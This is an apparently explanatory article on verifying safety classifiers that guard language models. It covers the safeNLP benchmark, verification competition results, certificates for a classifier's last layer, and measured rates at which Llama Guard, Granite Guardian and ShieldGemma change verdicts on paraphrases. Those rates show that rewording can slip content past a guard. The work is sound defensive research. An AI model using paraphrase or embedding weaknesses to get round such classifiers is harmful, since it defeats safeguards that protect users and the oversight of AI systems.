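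They propose placing the verified network in front of a language model as a filter, which would send robot questions or medical queries to a system with fixed, rule-based answers. They think the filter should use both the certified boxes and the network's decision, so that the network can catch questions outside the boxes. But Marabou has proved that the network flags every point in a certified box, so a filter that uses both makes the same decisions as the network alone. The operator can use the certificates to predict how the filter will treat part of the embedding space, but only needs to run the network to filter a particular question.

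## The safeNLP benchmark and how far solvers scale

Casadio and colleagues turned their sentence classifiers into safeNLP, a public benchmark for verification tools. Since 2024 it has been part of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where the organisers run research teams' tools on the same problems, using rented machines of equal cost.

safeNLP has two networks of the kind described in the previous section, one for robot questions and one for medical queries. Each has 30 inputs and 4,226 parameters. Casadio and colleagues trained both with PGD inside boxes around reworded sentences. For each box, a tool must either prove that the network assigns every point to the right class or produce a counterexample. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, give the size of the test as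 1,080 randomly selected boxes, with a limit of 20 seconds each. That adds up to six hours, the most that the competition allows for one benchmark.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

In each of the three years, at least one tool decided every box. The later figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

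| Year | Boxes proved | Boxes with a counterexample | Open | Tools that decided every box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 421 (39.0%) | 659 | 0 | α,β-CROWN |
| 2025 | 433 (40.1%) | 647 | 0 | α,β-CROWN |
| 2026 | 418 (38.7%) | 662 | 0 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck |

The differences between years are no larger than chance would produce if each year's boxes were a new random sample. The other tools have changed more. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, proved 277 boxes in 2024, 331 in 2025 and 387 in 2026, although its team moved to a machine with a graphics processor that last year. Vibecheck was new in 2026 and came second overall, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

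Most boxes take very little time. In 2026, α,β-CROWN typically found a counterexample in 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. It proved the easiest boxes in about 0.14 seconds and many of the harder ones in about one second, though one took 6.3 seconds. These times exclude the tool's 5.6-second startup. The 128 ReLUs have about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> combinations of on and off, so the tool can only have examined a tiny fraction.

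SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for a counterexample with PGD, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds. It never splits the problem into cases, as branch and bound does. In 2026 it found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418 provable boxes, so branch and bound matters only for the proofs on this benchmark.

### What the counterexamples mean

About 60% of the boxes contain a point that the network assigns to the wrong class. Because every box is already resolved, raising the certified share above about 40% would require a different network or different boxes, not a better solver. That share lies between the 22% for robot questions and the 73% for medical queries that Marabou had certified in comparable experiments by Casadio and colleagues.

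Because of the embedding gap, a counterexample may lie in an empty corner of the box, where no user could exploit it, or it may be close to a real rewording or even be one. The PGD-trained network of Casadio and colleagues missed about 6% of the reworded robot questions, and each box enclosed about 13 rewordings. If the errors were independent, 55% of the boxes would contain at least one rewording that the network gets wrong. Errors probably cluster, so the true share is likely lower, but empty corners may well not explain all of the failures. Running the network on the rewordings would show whether they do, and doesn't require a solver.

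### Points, penalties and wrong answers

A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time. A wrong answer loses 150 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. They have no comparable check for proofs, so a box counts as proved if a tool reports a proof and no other tool refutes it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

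| Tool | Points 2024 | Points 2025 | Points 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10,800 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 10,800 |
| PyRAT | 8,630 | 9,780 | 10,470 |
| CORA | 5,350 | 9,670 | 8,970 |
| nnenum | 9,480 | 9,760 | 310 |
| NeuralSAT | – | 10,700 | −3,270 |
| Marabou | −53,550 | – | – |

Marabou, whose proofs the previous section relied on, received 402 penalties in 2024. At least 118 of them must have been for boxes that α,β-CROWN had proved, so on those boxes Marabou reported counterexamples that failed the organisers' check, an error that cannot produce a false certificate. The other penalties, at most 284, were for boxes that do have counterexamples. These could be for false proofs or invalid counterexamples, and the published totals do not separate the two.

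Many penalties in this competition have had harmless causes. In 2024 the organisers penalised NeuralSAT and CORA for correct answers in the wrong file format, and correcting this raised NeuralSAT's main-track score from 0 to 1,113.1. In 2026 a new tool, Agate, received 661 penalties on safeNLP alone. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

SobolBox made a more fundamental kind of error because it relies on sampling, which, like red-teaming, cannot prove safety. It evaluates the network at many points in the box, searches further around the most suspicious ones, and reports that the property holds if the worst score it found is acceptable. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 SobolBox declared 816 safeNLP boxes safe, and 403 of these answers, about half, were wrong under the more lenient of that year's two scoring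 methods.

SuperSimple's PGD search would have done much better. It found a counterexample in every 2026 box that had one, so every box where it found nothing was provable. Someone who relied on that search alone would have made no mistakes on this benchmark, but could not have known that without proofs from other tools.

### Proofs in real arithmetic and networks in floating point

Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice. When the organisers reran a counterexample to check that it violated the property, the stricter method allowed no error and the other allowed an error of 10<sup>−6</sup>. SobolBox had 21 wrong answers on safeNLP under the stricter method and 403 under the other. So on about 380 boxes, the stricter method gave points both to a tool that reported a counterexample and to SobolBox, which declared the box safe. Many of these counterexamples presumably lay almost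 exactly on the edge of the box or on the boundary between the two classes.

Allowing a tolerance causes the opposite problem. In the two-input classifier from the section on exact solvers, the lowest score in a box of radius *r* is 0.7 − 2*r*. At radius 0.3499999 this score is 0.0000002, which is positive, so the certificate is correct. But a judge who allows an error of 10<sup>−6</sup> would accept the worst point in the box as a counterexample and penalise the tool that found the proof.

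Ladner and colleagues describe the compromise that the organisers adopted for 2026:

- The counterexample must lie inside the box exactly, with no tolerance.
- The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool that reported a proof.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 10<sup>−4</sup>, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample does not count against anyone else's proof.

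NeuralSAT's score probably fell from 10,700 points to −3,270 because of the new check, since both reports list the same version of the tool. In 2026, NeuralSAT had 573 accepted counterexamples and 86 penalties. The total of 659 is close to the 662 boxes that have counterexamples, so most of the penalties were probably for counterexamples that failed the check rather than for false proofs.

These rules stem from a difference between the network that a verifier analyzes and the one that a company runs. Most verifiers treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right but 1 if the subtraction comes first. Different processors add up a layer's products in different orders, and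 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. Fixing the software version makes the verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish what is true of the same network elsewhere.

A proof in real arithmetic can therefore be correct even though the deployed network gives the other answer for some point very near the threshold. For a network as small as safeNLP's, the risk is limited. Rounding in a sum of 128 terms changes the result by at most about 8 × 10<sup>−6</sup> of the terms' combined size. If the terms are of ordinary size, a certificate with a margin of 0.01 would still hold, while one with a margin of 10<sup>−6</sup> might not. A cautious user can have the verifier prove *f(x)* > τ + δ, with δ larger than the possible rounding error. The competition results do not include the margins, because the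 competition tests only whether the property holds.

Verifiers also round their own calculations, which can make a bound slightly too optimistic. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for this when it runs on a CPU. Rounding in the encoder matters less for a certificate about the head, because it moves the embedding only slightly. The certificate still applies if the embedding stays inside the box.

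### Size, inputs and undecided neurons

The other 2026 benchmarks show how α,β-CROWN performs on larger networks. The last column gives the number of problems it decided.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,226 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
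| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Solvers have become much faster on the oldest of these problems. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to complete 41 proofs of one property of the aircraft networks. α,β-CROWN now decides all 186 aircraft queries, each within a 116-second limit and many in about two seconds.

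The vision transformers are the models in the table most similar to a guard model, and they are tiny. One has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads in each layer. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, whose scaling factors are constant after training. Each colour value of a small image can change by up to 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 problems in 2026, leaving 77 open after 100 seconds each. It had proved 84 in 2024 and 125 in 2025, so progress seems to have stalled in the last year. Its success rate would be higher on ordinary images, because the team had removed those that a basic method could already verify.

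One tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, claimed far more, with proofs for all 200. It received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence that the proofs are sound, because the benchmark's designers had removed images with counterexamples that an attack could find. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also proved only 139 of the 418 provable safeNLP boxes and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Unsound results on these transformers would not be new, since the 2024 version of Marabou, according to Brix and colleagues, could declare problems safe when they should have had counterexamples.

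α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 problems, even though VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. Several factors besides size affect how hard a problem is to prove.

The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split a region with few dimensions into smaller parts. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, and five tools decided every problem on these networks. VGG16 has 150,528 inputs, but in some of its regions only a single pixel can change, so most of the network's ReLUs presumably stay either on or off throughout the region.

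Region size matters for the same reason, since a larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided. Training can outweigh this effect. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers that he had trained for certification at a particular radius, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For one architecture, the tool ran out of time on 1,433 of 10,000 images at radius 2/255 but only 132 at radius 8/255. The network trained for the larger radius was less accurate, at 58% compared with 85%.

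The clearest evidence about undecided ReLUs comes from a benchmark that leaves the function unchanged. A program named ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more undecided ReLUs. To see how this is possible, suppose that a unit's input *a* always lies between 1 and 3, so that the unit is always on and its output is *a*. Then

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - a) + 2$$

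and the right-hand side contains two ReLUs that may each be on or off. The property is as true as before, but the verifier has more cases to consider. α,β-CROWN decided all 120 problems in this benchmark in 2026, while NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, decided 57.

### From a small head to a whole guard model

Current solvers can handle a head like the ones in safeNLP. They have decided every box for three years in a row, usually in about a second or less. These results don't suggest that solvers can handle a complete guard model, which typically has 1 to 9 billion parameters, or roughly 13,000 to 120,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer. safeNLP is also the only language benchmark that the three competition reports describe, and its proofs don't cover the encoder.

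VGG16 suggests that parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a network can be verified. A text of 20 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each has 81,920 inputs, fewer than VGG16. If only one token's vector could change, and only slightly, a proof for a large transformer might be possible one day. But that proof would cover few rewordings, since rewording can change every token and the length of the text. Attention would also spread the change to all the other tokens, which makes a proof harder than for a changed pixel.

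NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so it does not rule out an end-to-end proof. The practical evidence against one is that verifiers still fail on many problems with two- and three-layer vision transformers, and the text transformers in the verification studies described earlier are far smaller than a guard model with billions of parameters. Erase-and-check gives a guarantee for guard models of any size, but only for added tokens, and it does not analyse the network. Work on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers, *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*.

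## Certifying only the last layer of a guardrail classifier

A verifier that cannot handle a whole guard model can still handle the part after the encoder. Kezins and colleagues take this approach in what they call the first formal safety analysis of "guardrail classifiers", their term for safety classifiers that protect a language model. They built one classifier each from BERT, GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and verified only the last layer, a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. Verifying this layer requires no solver because it has no ReLUs, whereas the safeNLP networks have 128 between the embedding and the verdict.

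### The lowest score over a box

Write *z* for the total *w* · *x* + *b* that goes into the sigmoid. Because σ rises with *z*, the lowest score in a box is at the point with the lowest total. The total has one term per coordinate, and in a box each coordinate can take any value between its limits, whatever the others do. Each term can therefore be minimised separately. If the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is positive, the term is smallest at the lower limit *l<sub>i</sub>*, and if it is negative, at the upper limit *u<sub>i</sub>*. With *d* coordinates, the lowest total is

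$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)$$

One corner of the box has this total, so the bound is exact. If σ(*z*<sub>min</sub>) exceeds the threshold τ, the classifier flags the whole box, and the answer is UNSAT. Otherwise that corner is a counterexample, and the answer is SAT.

Here is an example with three coordinates and *b* = 0.3.

| Coordinate | Weight | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst value | Contribution |
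|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| *x*<sub>3</sub> | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, so the lowest total is 0.5 and the lowest score is 0.62. The opposite corner, (1.0, 0.2, 0.4), has a total of 2.3 and a score of 0.91. The formula certifies the box at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, where the point (0.6, 0.8, −0.4) is a counterexample.

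This is interval bound propagation for a single layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) had already noted that the bounds have a closed form for such layers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes them in terms of the centre μ of the box and its half-widths *r*, which for this head gives

$$w \cdot \mu + b \;\pm\; |w| \cdot r$$

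In the example, the centre (0.8, 0.5, 0) has a total of 1.4, and the half-widths (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) can change it by up to 0.9 in either direction. Interval bounds are exact for a linear head because it uses each coordinate only once. They were loose for the two-input classifier in the section on exact solvers because both hidden units used the same coordinates.

A box for Llama 3.1 8B has 2<sup>4096</sup> corners, but the signs of the weights give the worst one directly. The number of multiplications depends on the encoder's width, not its depth. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 405-billion-parameter model's embeddings have 16,384 coordinates, so that model would need only four times as many multiplications despite being about 50 times as large.

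The formula would also work for linear probes like the one in Anthropic's safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that such probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks, so the linear case is relevant in practice.

### Three classifiers and two thresholds

Kezins and colleagues trained their classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a public dataset for guard models, and used ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 minority groups, for the rest of their work. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (*ToxiGen*, 2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write the 274,186 statements, prompting it with toxic examples for half of them. About 98% of the statements contain no profanity, so a list of banned words would miss them.

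Kezins and colleagues used 10,000 harmful ToxiGen records to build their regions. They tested each classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records and used the results to set two thresholds for it. The optimal threshold maximizes the share of harmful records the classifier flags plus the share of harmless records it lets through. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score of any harmful test record, so the classifier flags all 100.

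| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful records flagged | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 (optimal) | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| BERT | 0.13 (pessimistic) | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (optimal) | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 (pessimistic) | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 (both) | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

Llama is clearly the best of the three classifiers, with an AUC of 0.9937, compared with 0.9560 for BERT and 0.8229 for GPT-2. AUC is the probability that a random harmful record scores higher than a random harmless one. The pessimistic thresholds of the two smaller classifiers would be hard to use in practice because they flag most harmless text.

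### Every box contains a counterexample

The simplest region is a single box around the embeddings of all 10,000 harmful records, rotated to fit them as in Casadio et al. Rotating the weights the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the formula stays exact.

The second construction uses several smaller boxes, one for each group of embeddings that point in similar directions. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds the groups. The user sets the minimum group size but not the number of groups. The minimum was 500 records for BERT, 350 for GPT-2 and 25 for Llama.

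Verification returned SAT for both constructions, on all three classifiers and at both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers offers a strict guarantee over the harmful region. When they ran the classifiers on the records used to build the boxes, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below even the pessimistic thresholds.

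The single box had to fail because it contains every record used to build it, including one that the classifier lets through. Any smaller box that contains such a record must also fail. HDBSCAN can leave outlying points out of every group, so some of the smaller boxes may have passed. The paper gives one result per set of boxes, but not how many boxes failed or the lowest score in each.

Kezins and colleagues read the low scores as confirmation that the SAT results reflect real misclassifications rather than empty space in the boxes. The scores are evidence of misclassification, but they come from an ordinary test in which the classifier is run on known texts. Once that test has found a miss, SAT adds no information about the classifier.

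The low scores also show that 100 test records are too few to establish that a threshold will catch all harmful text. Llama's threshold of 0.80 caught every harmful record in the test set, but at least one of the 10,000 records scored 0.003. A threshold low enough to catch that record would presumably flag far more harmless text.

Some of the low scores may be correct. ToxiGen labels a statement by the examples in GPT-3's prompt, not by what GPT-3 wrote. When Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate a sample, the raters judged only 42 of 62 statements from toxic examples to be toxic. They judged only 25 of 62 to be toxic when another method steered GPT-3 towards text that fools a toxicity classifier. These ratings do not apply directly to the 10,000 records, because the low-scoring records that Kezins and colleagues print also include the examples given to GPT-3. In one, a harmless reply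 about local news articles follows a list of sexist remarks, so whether the low score is a mistake depends on whether the classifier is supposed to judge the list or the reply.

### For a linear head, testing the points certifies their convex hull

If every record had passed instead, the infinitely many points between the records would also pass, because the head is linear. A proof covering those points would therefore add nothing to the test.

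Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>N</sub>* be the embeddings of the tested texts. Every point *x* in their convex hull is a weighted average of them:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \lambda_j p_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{N} \lambda_j = 1$$

Since the λ<sub>*j*</sub> add up to 1, the constant *b* can go inside the sum, and the total at *x* is the same weighted average of the totals at the tested points:

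$$w \cdot x + b = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \lambda_j\,(w \cdot p_j + b) \;\ge\; \min_j\,(w \cdot p_j + b)$$

If all *N* texts score above the threshold, so does every point in the hull, because its score is an average of theirs and cannot be lower than the lowest of them. If one text does not, its embedding is a counterexample within the hull. Certifying the hull is therefore equivalent to testing the *N* texts.

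With a ReLU network, however, two points can pass a threshold while a point between them fails. For example, a head with one input *x* and output ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) − 0.5 gives 0.5 at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, but −0.5 at *x* = 0. If the threshold is 0.5, the first two points pass and the third fails. So for a head with hidden layers, a proof can show that the points between the tested ones also pass, which the tests alone cannot show.

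With a linear head, if every text used to build a box passes the threshold, so does every point in their convex hull, and any failure in the box must lie outside the hull. Suppose the three-coordinate box above came from three harmful texts with the embeddings (0.6, 0.2, 0), (1.0, 0.8, −0.4) and (0.8, 0.5, 0.4). Their totals are 1.3, 1.3 and 1.6, so all three score at least 0.78 and pass a threshold of 0.7, as does everything in the triangle between them. The verifier still returns SAT for the box because the corner (0.6, 0.8, −0.4), which combines the first text's *x*<sub>1</sub> with the second text's *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>, falls below the threshold.

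With thousands of coordinates, the worst corner is much further from the real embeddings. Suppose 4,096 coordinates vary independently and matter equally to the total. High and low values largely cancel in a real embedding, so the total varies only √4096 = 64 times as much as a single term. At the worst corner, all 4,096 terms are at their lowest together, so the total is about 64 times as far below the average as the lowest total of any record. Even a classifier that caught all 10,000 records would probably fail on such a box.

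Probably no text has an embedding near that corner. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) measured the final token's last-layer vectors in Llama 3.1 8B before any fine-tuning and found that their lengths cluster around 140. If the coordinates were roughly normally distributed around zero, a corner of a box around 10,000 such vectors would be almost four times as far from the origin as a typical vector.

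The hull has the opposite problem, since new texts hardly ever fall inside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured this for images, using embeddings from a trained image network. Even when they kept 30 of the 512 coordinates, the hull of a million ImageNet training images contained only about 1% of the test images. With 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 records, the share would be practically zero. Any coverage of new prompts therefore has to come from the part of the box outside the hull, which also contains the artificial corners.

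The largest region that anyone could certify for a linear head is already known. It is the set of all *x* for which

$$w \cdot x + b > \ln\frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}$$

The classifier flags exactly the embeddings on one side of a flat boundary, so every certifiable box lies on that side. A certificate for the last layer therefore adds no information about the classifier's verdicts beyond what is already in the layer's weights. The open question is which texts the encoder places on each side.

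### How many unseen prompts the boxes contain

To measure coverage, Kezins and colleagues rebuilt the regions from 9,900 harmful records and counted how many of the remaining 100 fell inside. They call this share the region's recall, which is different from the classifier's recall.

| Classifier | Regions | Recall | "Precision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | One box | 83% | 56% |
| GPT-2 | Several boxes | about 61% | about 65% |
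| Llama 3.1 8B | One box | 23% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Several boxes | 28% at most | about 64% |

For Llama, the most accurate classifier, a box around 9,900 harmful records missed 77 of the 100 new ones. Splitting the box captured at most five more, which could be chance. BERT's boxes excluded nearly all the harmless records, but splitting the boxes lowered recall there too.

Precision usually means the share of records inside a region that are harmful. Kezins and colleagues define it as the share of harmless records that stay outside, which is normally called specificity. By their definition, Llama's single box contained 11 of the 100 harmless records and GPT-2's contained 44. By the usual definition, the counts would be about three for Llama and 65 for GPT-2. By either definition, a certificate for GPT-2's box would have proved many false alarms.

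The paper attributes Llama's low recall to harmful prompts being spread over a vast region of its embedding space. Spread alone would not lower recall, because a box around widely scattered points is also wide. The number of coordinates matters more, because a new record must fall within the box's range on every axis. Along one fixed axis, a new record from the same source falls outside the range of 9,900 others with a probability of 2 in 9,901. If the axes were independent, a box with 4,096 of them would contain about 44% of new records, and one with 768, the embedding size of the smallest GPT-2, would contain about 86%.

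The second figure is close to the 83% measured for GPT-2, so much of Llama's shortfall would occur regardless of how the model represented harm. The rotation may account for part of the rest. It is fitted to the same 9,900 records, so it makes the box narrowest in the directions where those records vary least, and new records may vary more in those directions.

Even 23% is a generous estimate of coverage for real users' text. GPT-3 wrote the held-out records from the same pools of example sentences as the other records, and each group and label had only 20 to 50 of these sentences. The test therefore measures coverage of more text from the same generator, and it includes no deliberate rewordings.

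### Gaussian mixtures

The third kind of region has no edges. A Gaussian mixture describes the harmful embeddings as a blend of *K* bell-shaped clouds, each with a share π<sub>*c*</sub> of the total, a centre μ<sub>*c*</sub> and a covariance matrix Σ<sub>*c*</sub>, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. A weighted sum of normally distributed coordinates is itself normally distributed, so each cloud gives a bell curve for the total *z*, with mean *m<sub>c</sub>* and standard deviation *s<sub>c</sub>*:

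$$m_c = w \cdot \mu_c + b, \qquad s_c = \sqrt{w^{T} \Sigma_c\, w}$$

If *t* is the total at which the score equals τ, the probability that a random point from the mixture scores above τ is

$$P = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, \Phi\!\left( \frac{m_c - t}{s_c} \right), \qquad t = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

where Φ(*a*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *a*. For example, a threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a total of 1.39. Suppose that one cloud has 60% of the weight and totals averaging 3, and the other has 40% and totals averaging 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. About 95% of the first cloud and 73% of the second lie above the threshold, so *P* is 0.86.

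Kezins and colleagues call these values probabilistic certificates. The last column of the table gives the share of the 100 harmful records that each classifier flagged at the optimal threshold in the ordinary test.

| Classifier | Clouds | Mixture value, optimal threshold | Mixture value, pessimistic threshold | Flagged in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
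| BERT | 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The formula is exact for the mixture, but the mixture is a model of the embeddings, so the share of real harmful prompts that score above Llama's threshold may not be 80%. If 20% scored below it, the chance that 100 random harmful records would all reach 0.80 would be about 2 in 10 billion. The mixture value for Llama is therefore far too low, unless the test records are unusually easy.

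A likely cause is the simplified covariance matrix. A full matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to estimate from 10,000 records, so Kezins and colleagues kept only the variance of each coordinate and ignored how the coordinates vary together. For example, if two coordinates have variance 1, correlation 0.8, and weights of 1 and −1, their difference has a variance of 0.4, but the simplified matrix gives 2. If that difference averages 1 above the threshold, its true probability of passing is 94%, but the simplified model gives 76%. If both weights are positive, the simplified model overstates the probability instead.

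BERT's value jumps from 0.55 to 1.00 between the two thresholds, which Kezins and colleagues call a "coverage collapse". The mixture has only one component, so both values come from the same bell curve. Together they place its centre at a score of about 0.5, very close to the optimal threshold of 0.48, so a small shift in the threshold moves many modelled points from one side to the other. In the actual test, however, BERT flagged 86% at the optimal threshold. Either the real scores are far from bell-shaped, or the 100 test records are easier than the other 10,000.

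The probability of 1.00 is rounded, so it is not a guarantee for every prompt either. One of the records used to fit BERT's mixture scored 0.070, below the pessimistic threshold of 0.13. At that threshold, BERT also flags 59 of 100 harmless records.

The mixtures describe where new records fall much better than boxes do. Llama's simplified mixture contained up to 97% of the unseen harmful records, counting a record as inside if its density is above the 5th percentile. But that cut-off leaves about 95% inside by design, so the result mainly shows that the new records resemble the old ones, and it does not mean that the classifier flags them.

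Kezins and colleagues could have reported a more direct figure, the share of the 10,000 records that score above the threshold. They had already computed the embeddings, but they publish only the lowest scores. Counting the records requires no assumption about normal distributions. If a classifier flagged all of 10,000 randomly drawn records, we could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.03% of prompts from the same source.

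### The case for auditing heads

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only the head, not the encoder, and that nobody can turn a counterexample back into a prompt. Their regions cover only the kinds of harm in the 10,000 records. Requests for help with weapons, for help with self-harm, or for private information would each need their own records. They also acknowledge that boxes fit worse as the number of coordinates grows. Tighter, non-convex shapes might help, but they think these would lose the simple formula.

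They argue that the method makes rigorous audits easier for systems where failures would be serious. It requires no change to a deployed classifier, and training and verifying all three took about four hours of GPU time. The calculation gives the same answer each time, so an outside auditor with the weights and the regions can reproduce it more easily than a red-teaming exercise. Because a published weakness could help an attacker who has the model's weights, they recommend treating the results for deployed models as sensitive.

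Verification is reproducible, but so is scoring a fixed list of prompts, and each miss on such a list is an actual text that developers can examine. For a linear head, an auditor learns more from the scores of the 10,000 prompts than from the single verdict on the box around them. The formula would add something if a box passed, because the auditor could then measure how many new prompts fall inside it, but none of the published sets of boxes passed. Verification can reveal more about a head with hidden layers, since such a head can fail between points that all pass. Solvers already handle these heads at the size used in safeNLP.

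## How often guard models change their verdict on a paraphrase

Nobody can yet verify a whole guard model, but anyone with access to one can run it on several wordings of the same text and count how often its verdict changes. A certificate for the head does not rule out such changes, because a paraphrase's embedding may fall outside the certified region. Pinneri and Louizos counted them in detail for chatbot replies, testing two sizes each of Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 and 8 billion) and Google's ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion).

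Pinneri and Louizos generated the replies by running Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, on prompts from ToxiGen. They then used the same model to reword each reply and to judge which rewordings kept the meaning. On their scale, a high score means safe, so a guard flags replies that score below 0.5.

Their main measure is the label flip rate, the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase gets a different verdict from the original. For a group *B* of replies, with *A*(*a*) for the paraphrases of reply *a* and *G* for the guard model, it is

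$$\mathrm{LFR}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{a \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\exists\, a' \in A(a):\ \mathrm{label}(G(a')) \neq \mathrm{label}(G(a))\,\big]$$

They sort the replies into three bins by the score of the original wording: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) and confidently safe (0.75 and above).

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
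| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips are unsurprising in the ambiguous bin, where a small change can move the score across 0.5. The flips in the first column are more worrying, because each one means the guard would block a reply in one wording and pass it in another.

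### What the percentages count

A reply counts toward the rate if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict. If each of *n* paraphrases changes the verdict independently with probability *q*, the expected rate is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A rate of 50% could mean that 13% of paraphrases change the verdict if each reply has five, or only 3.4% if each has 20. Adding paraphrases can raise the rate but never lower it. The rate is useful for judging whether a verdict survives every rewording, but it overstates how often a single rewording changes the verdict.

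The bins also differ greatly in size. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the sizes, but a rate of 0.06% is possible only if Granite's safe bin contains at least about 1,540 replies. The unsafe-side rates match small fractions, such as 5/14 for the smaller Granite and 17/32 for the smaller ShieldGemma. If 5 of 14 is the actual count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%, which is too wide a range to rank the models by the first column.

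Selection probably raises the unsafe rates as well. The guards score nearly all these replies as safe, so a low score is unusual and may be due partly to the reply's content and partly to its wording. A paraphrase changes the wording, so its score will tend to be closer to the typical one, which is safe. A test set with more blatantly harmful replies might produce far fewer flips.

Rough totals give a different impression from the table. If the test set has about 1,650 replies and the real counts are the smallest whole numbers whose ratios match the published rates, the larger Llama Guard would change its verdict on about 1.3% of all replies and the smaller one on about 3%.

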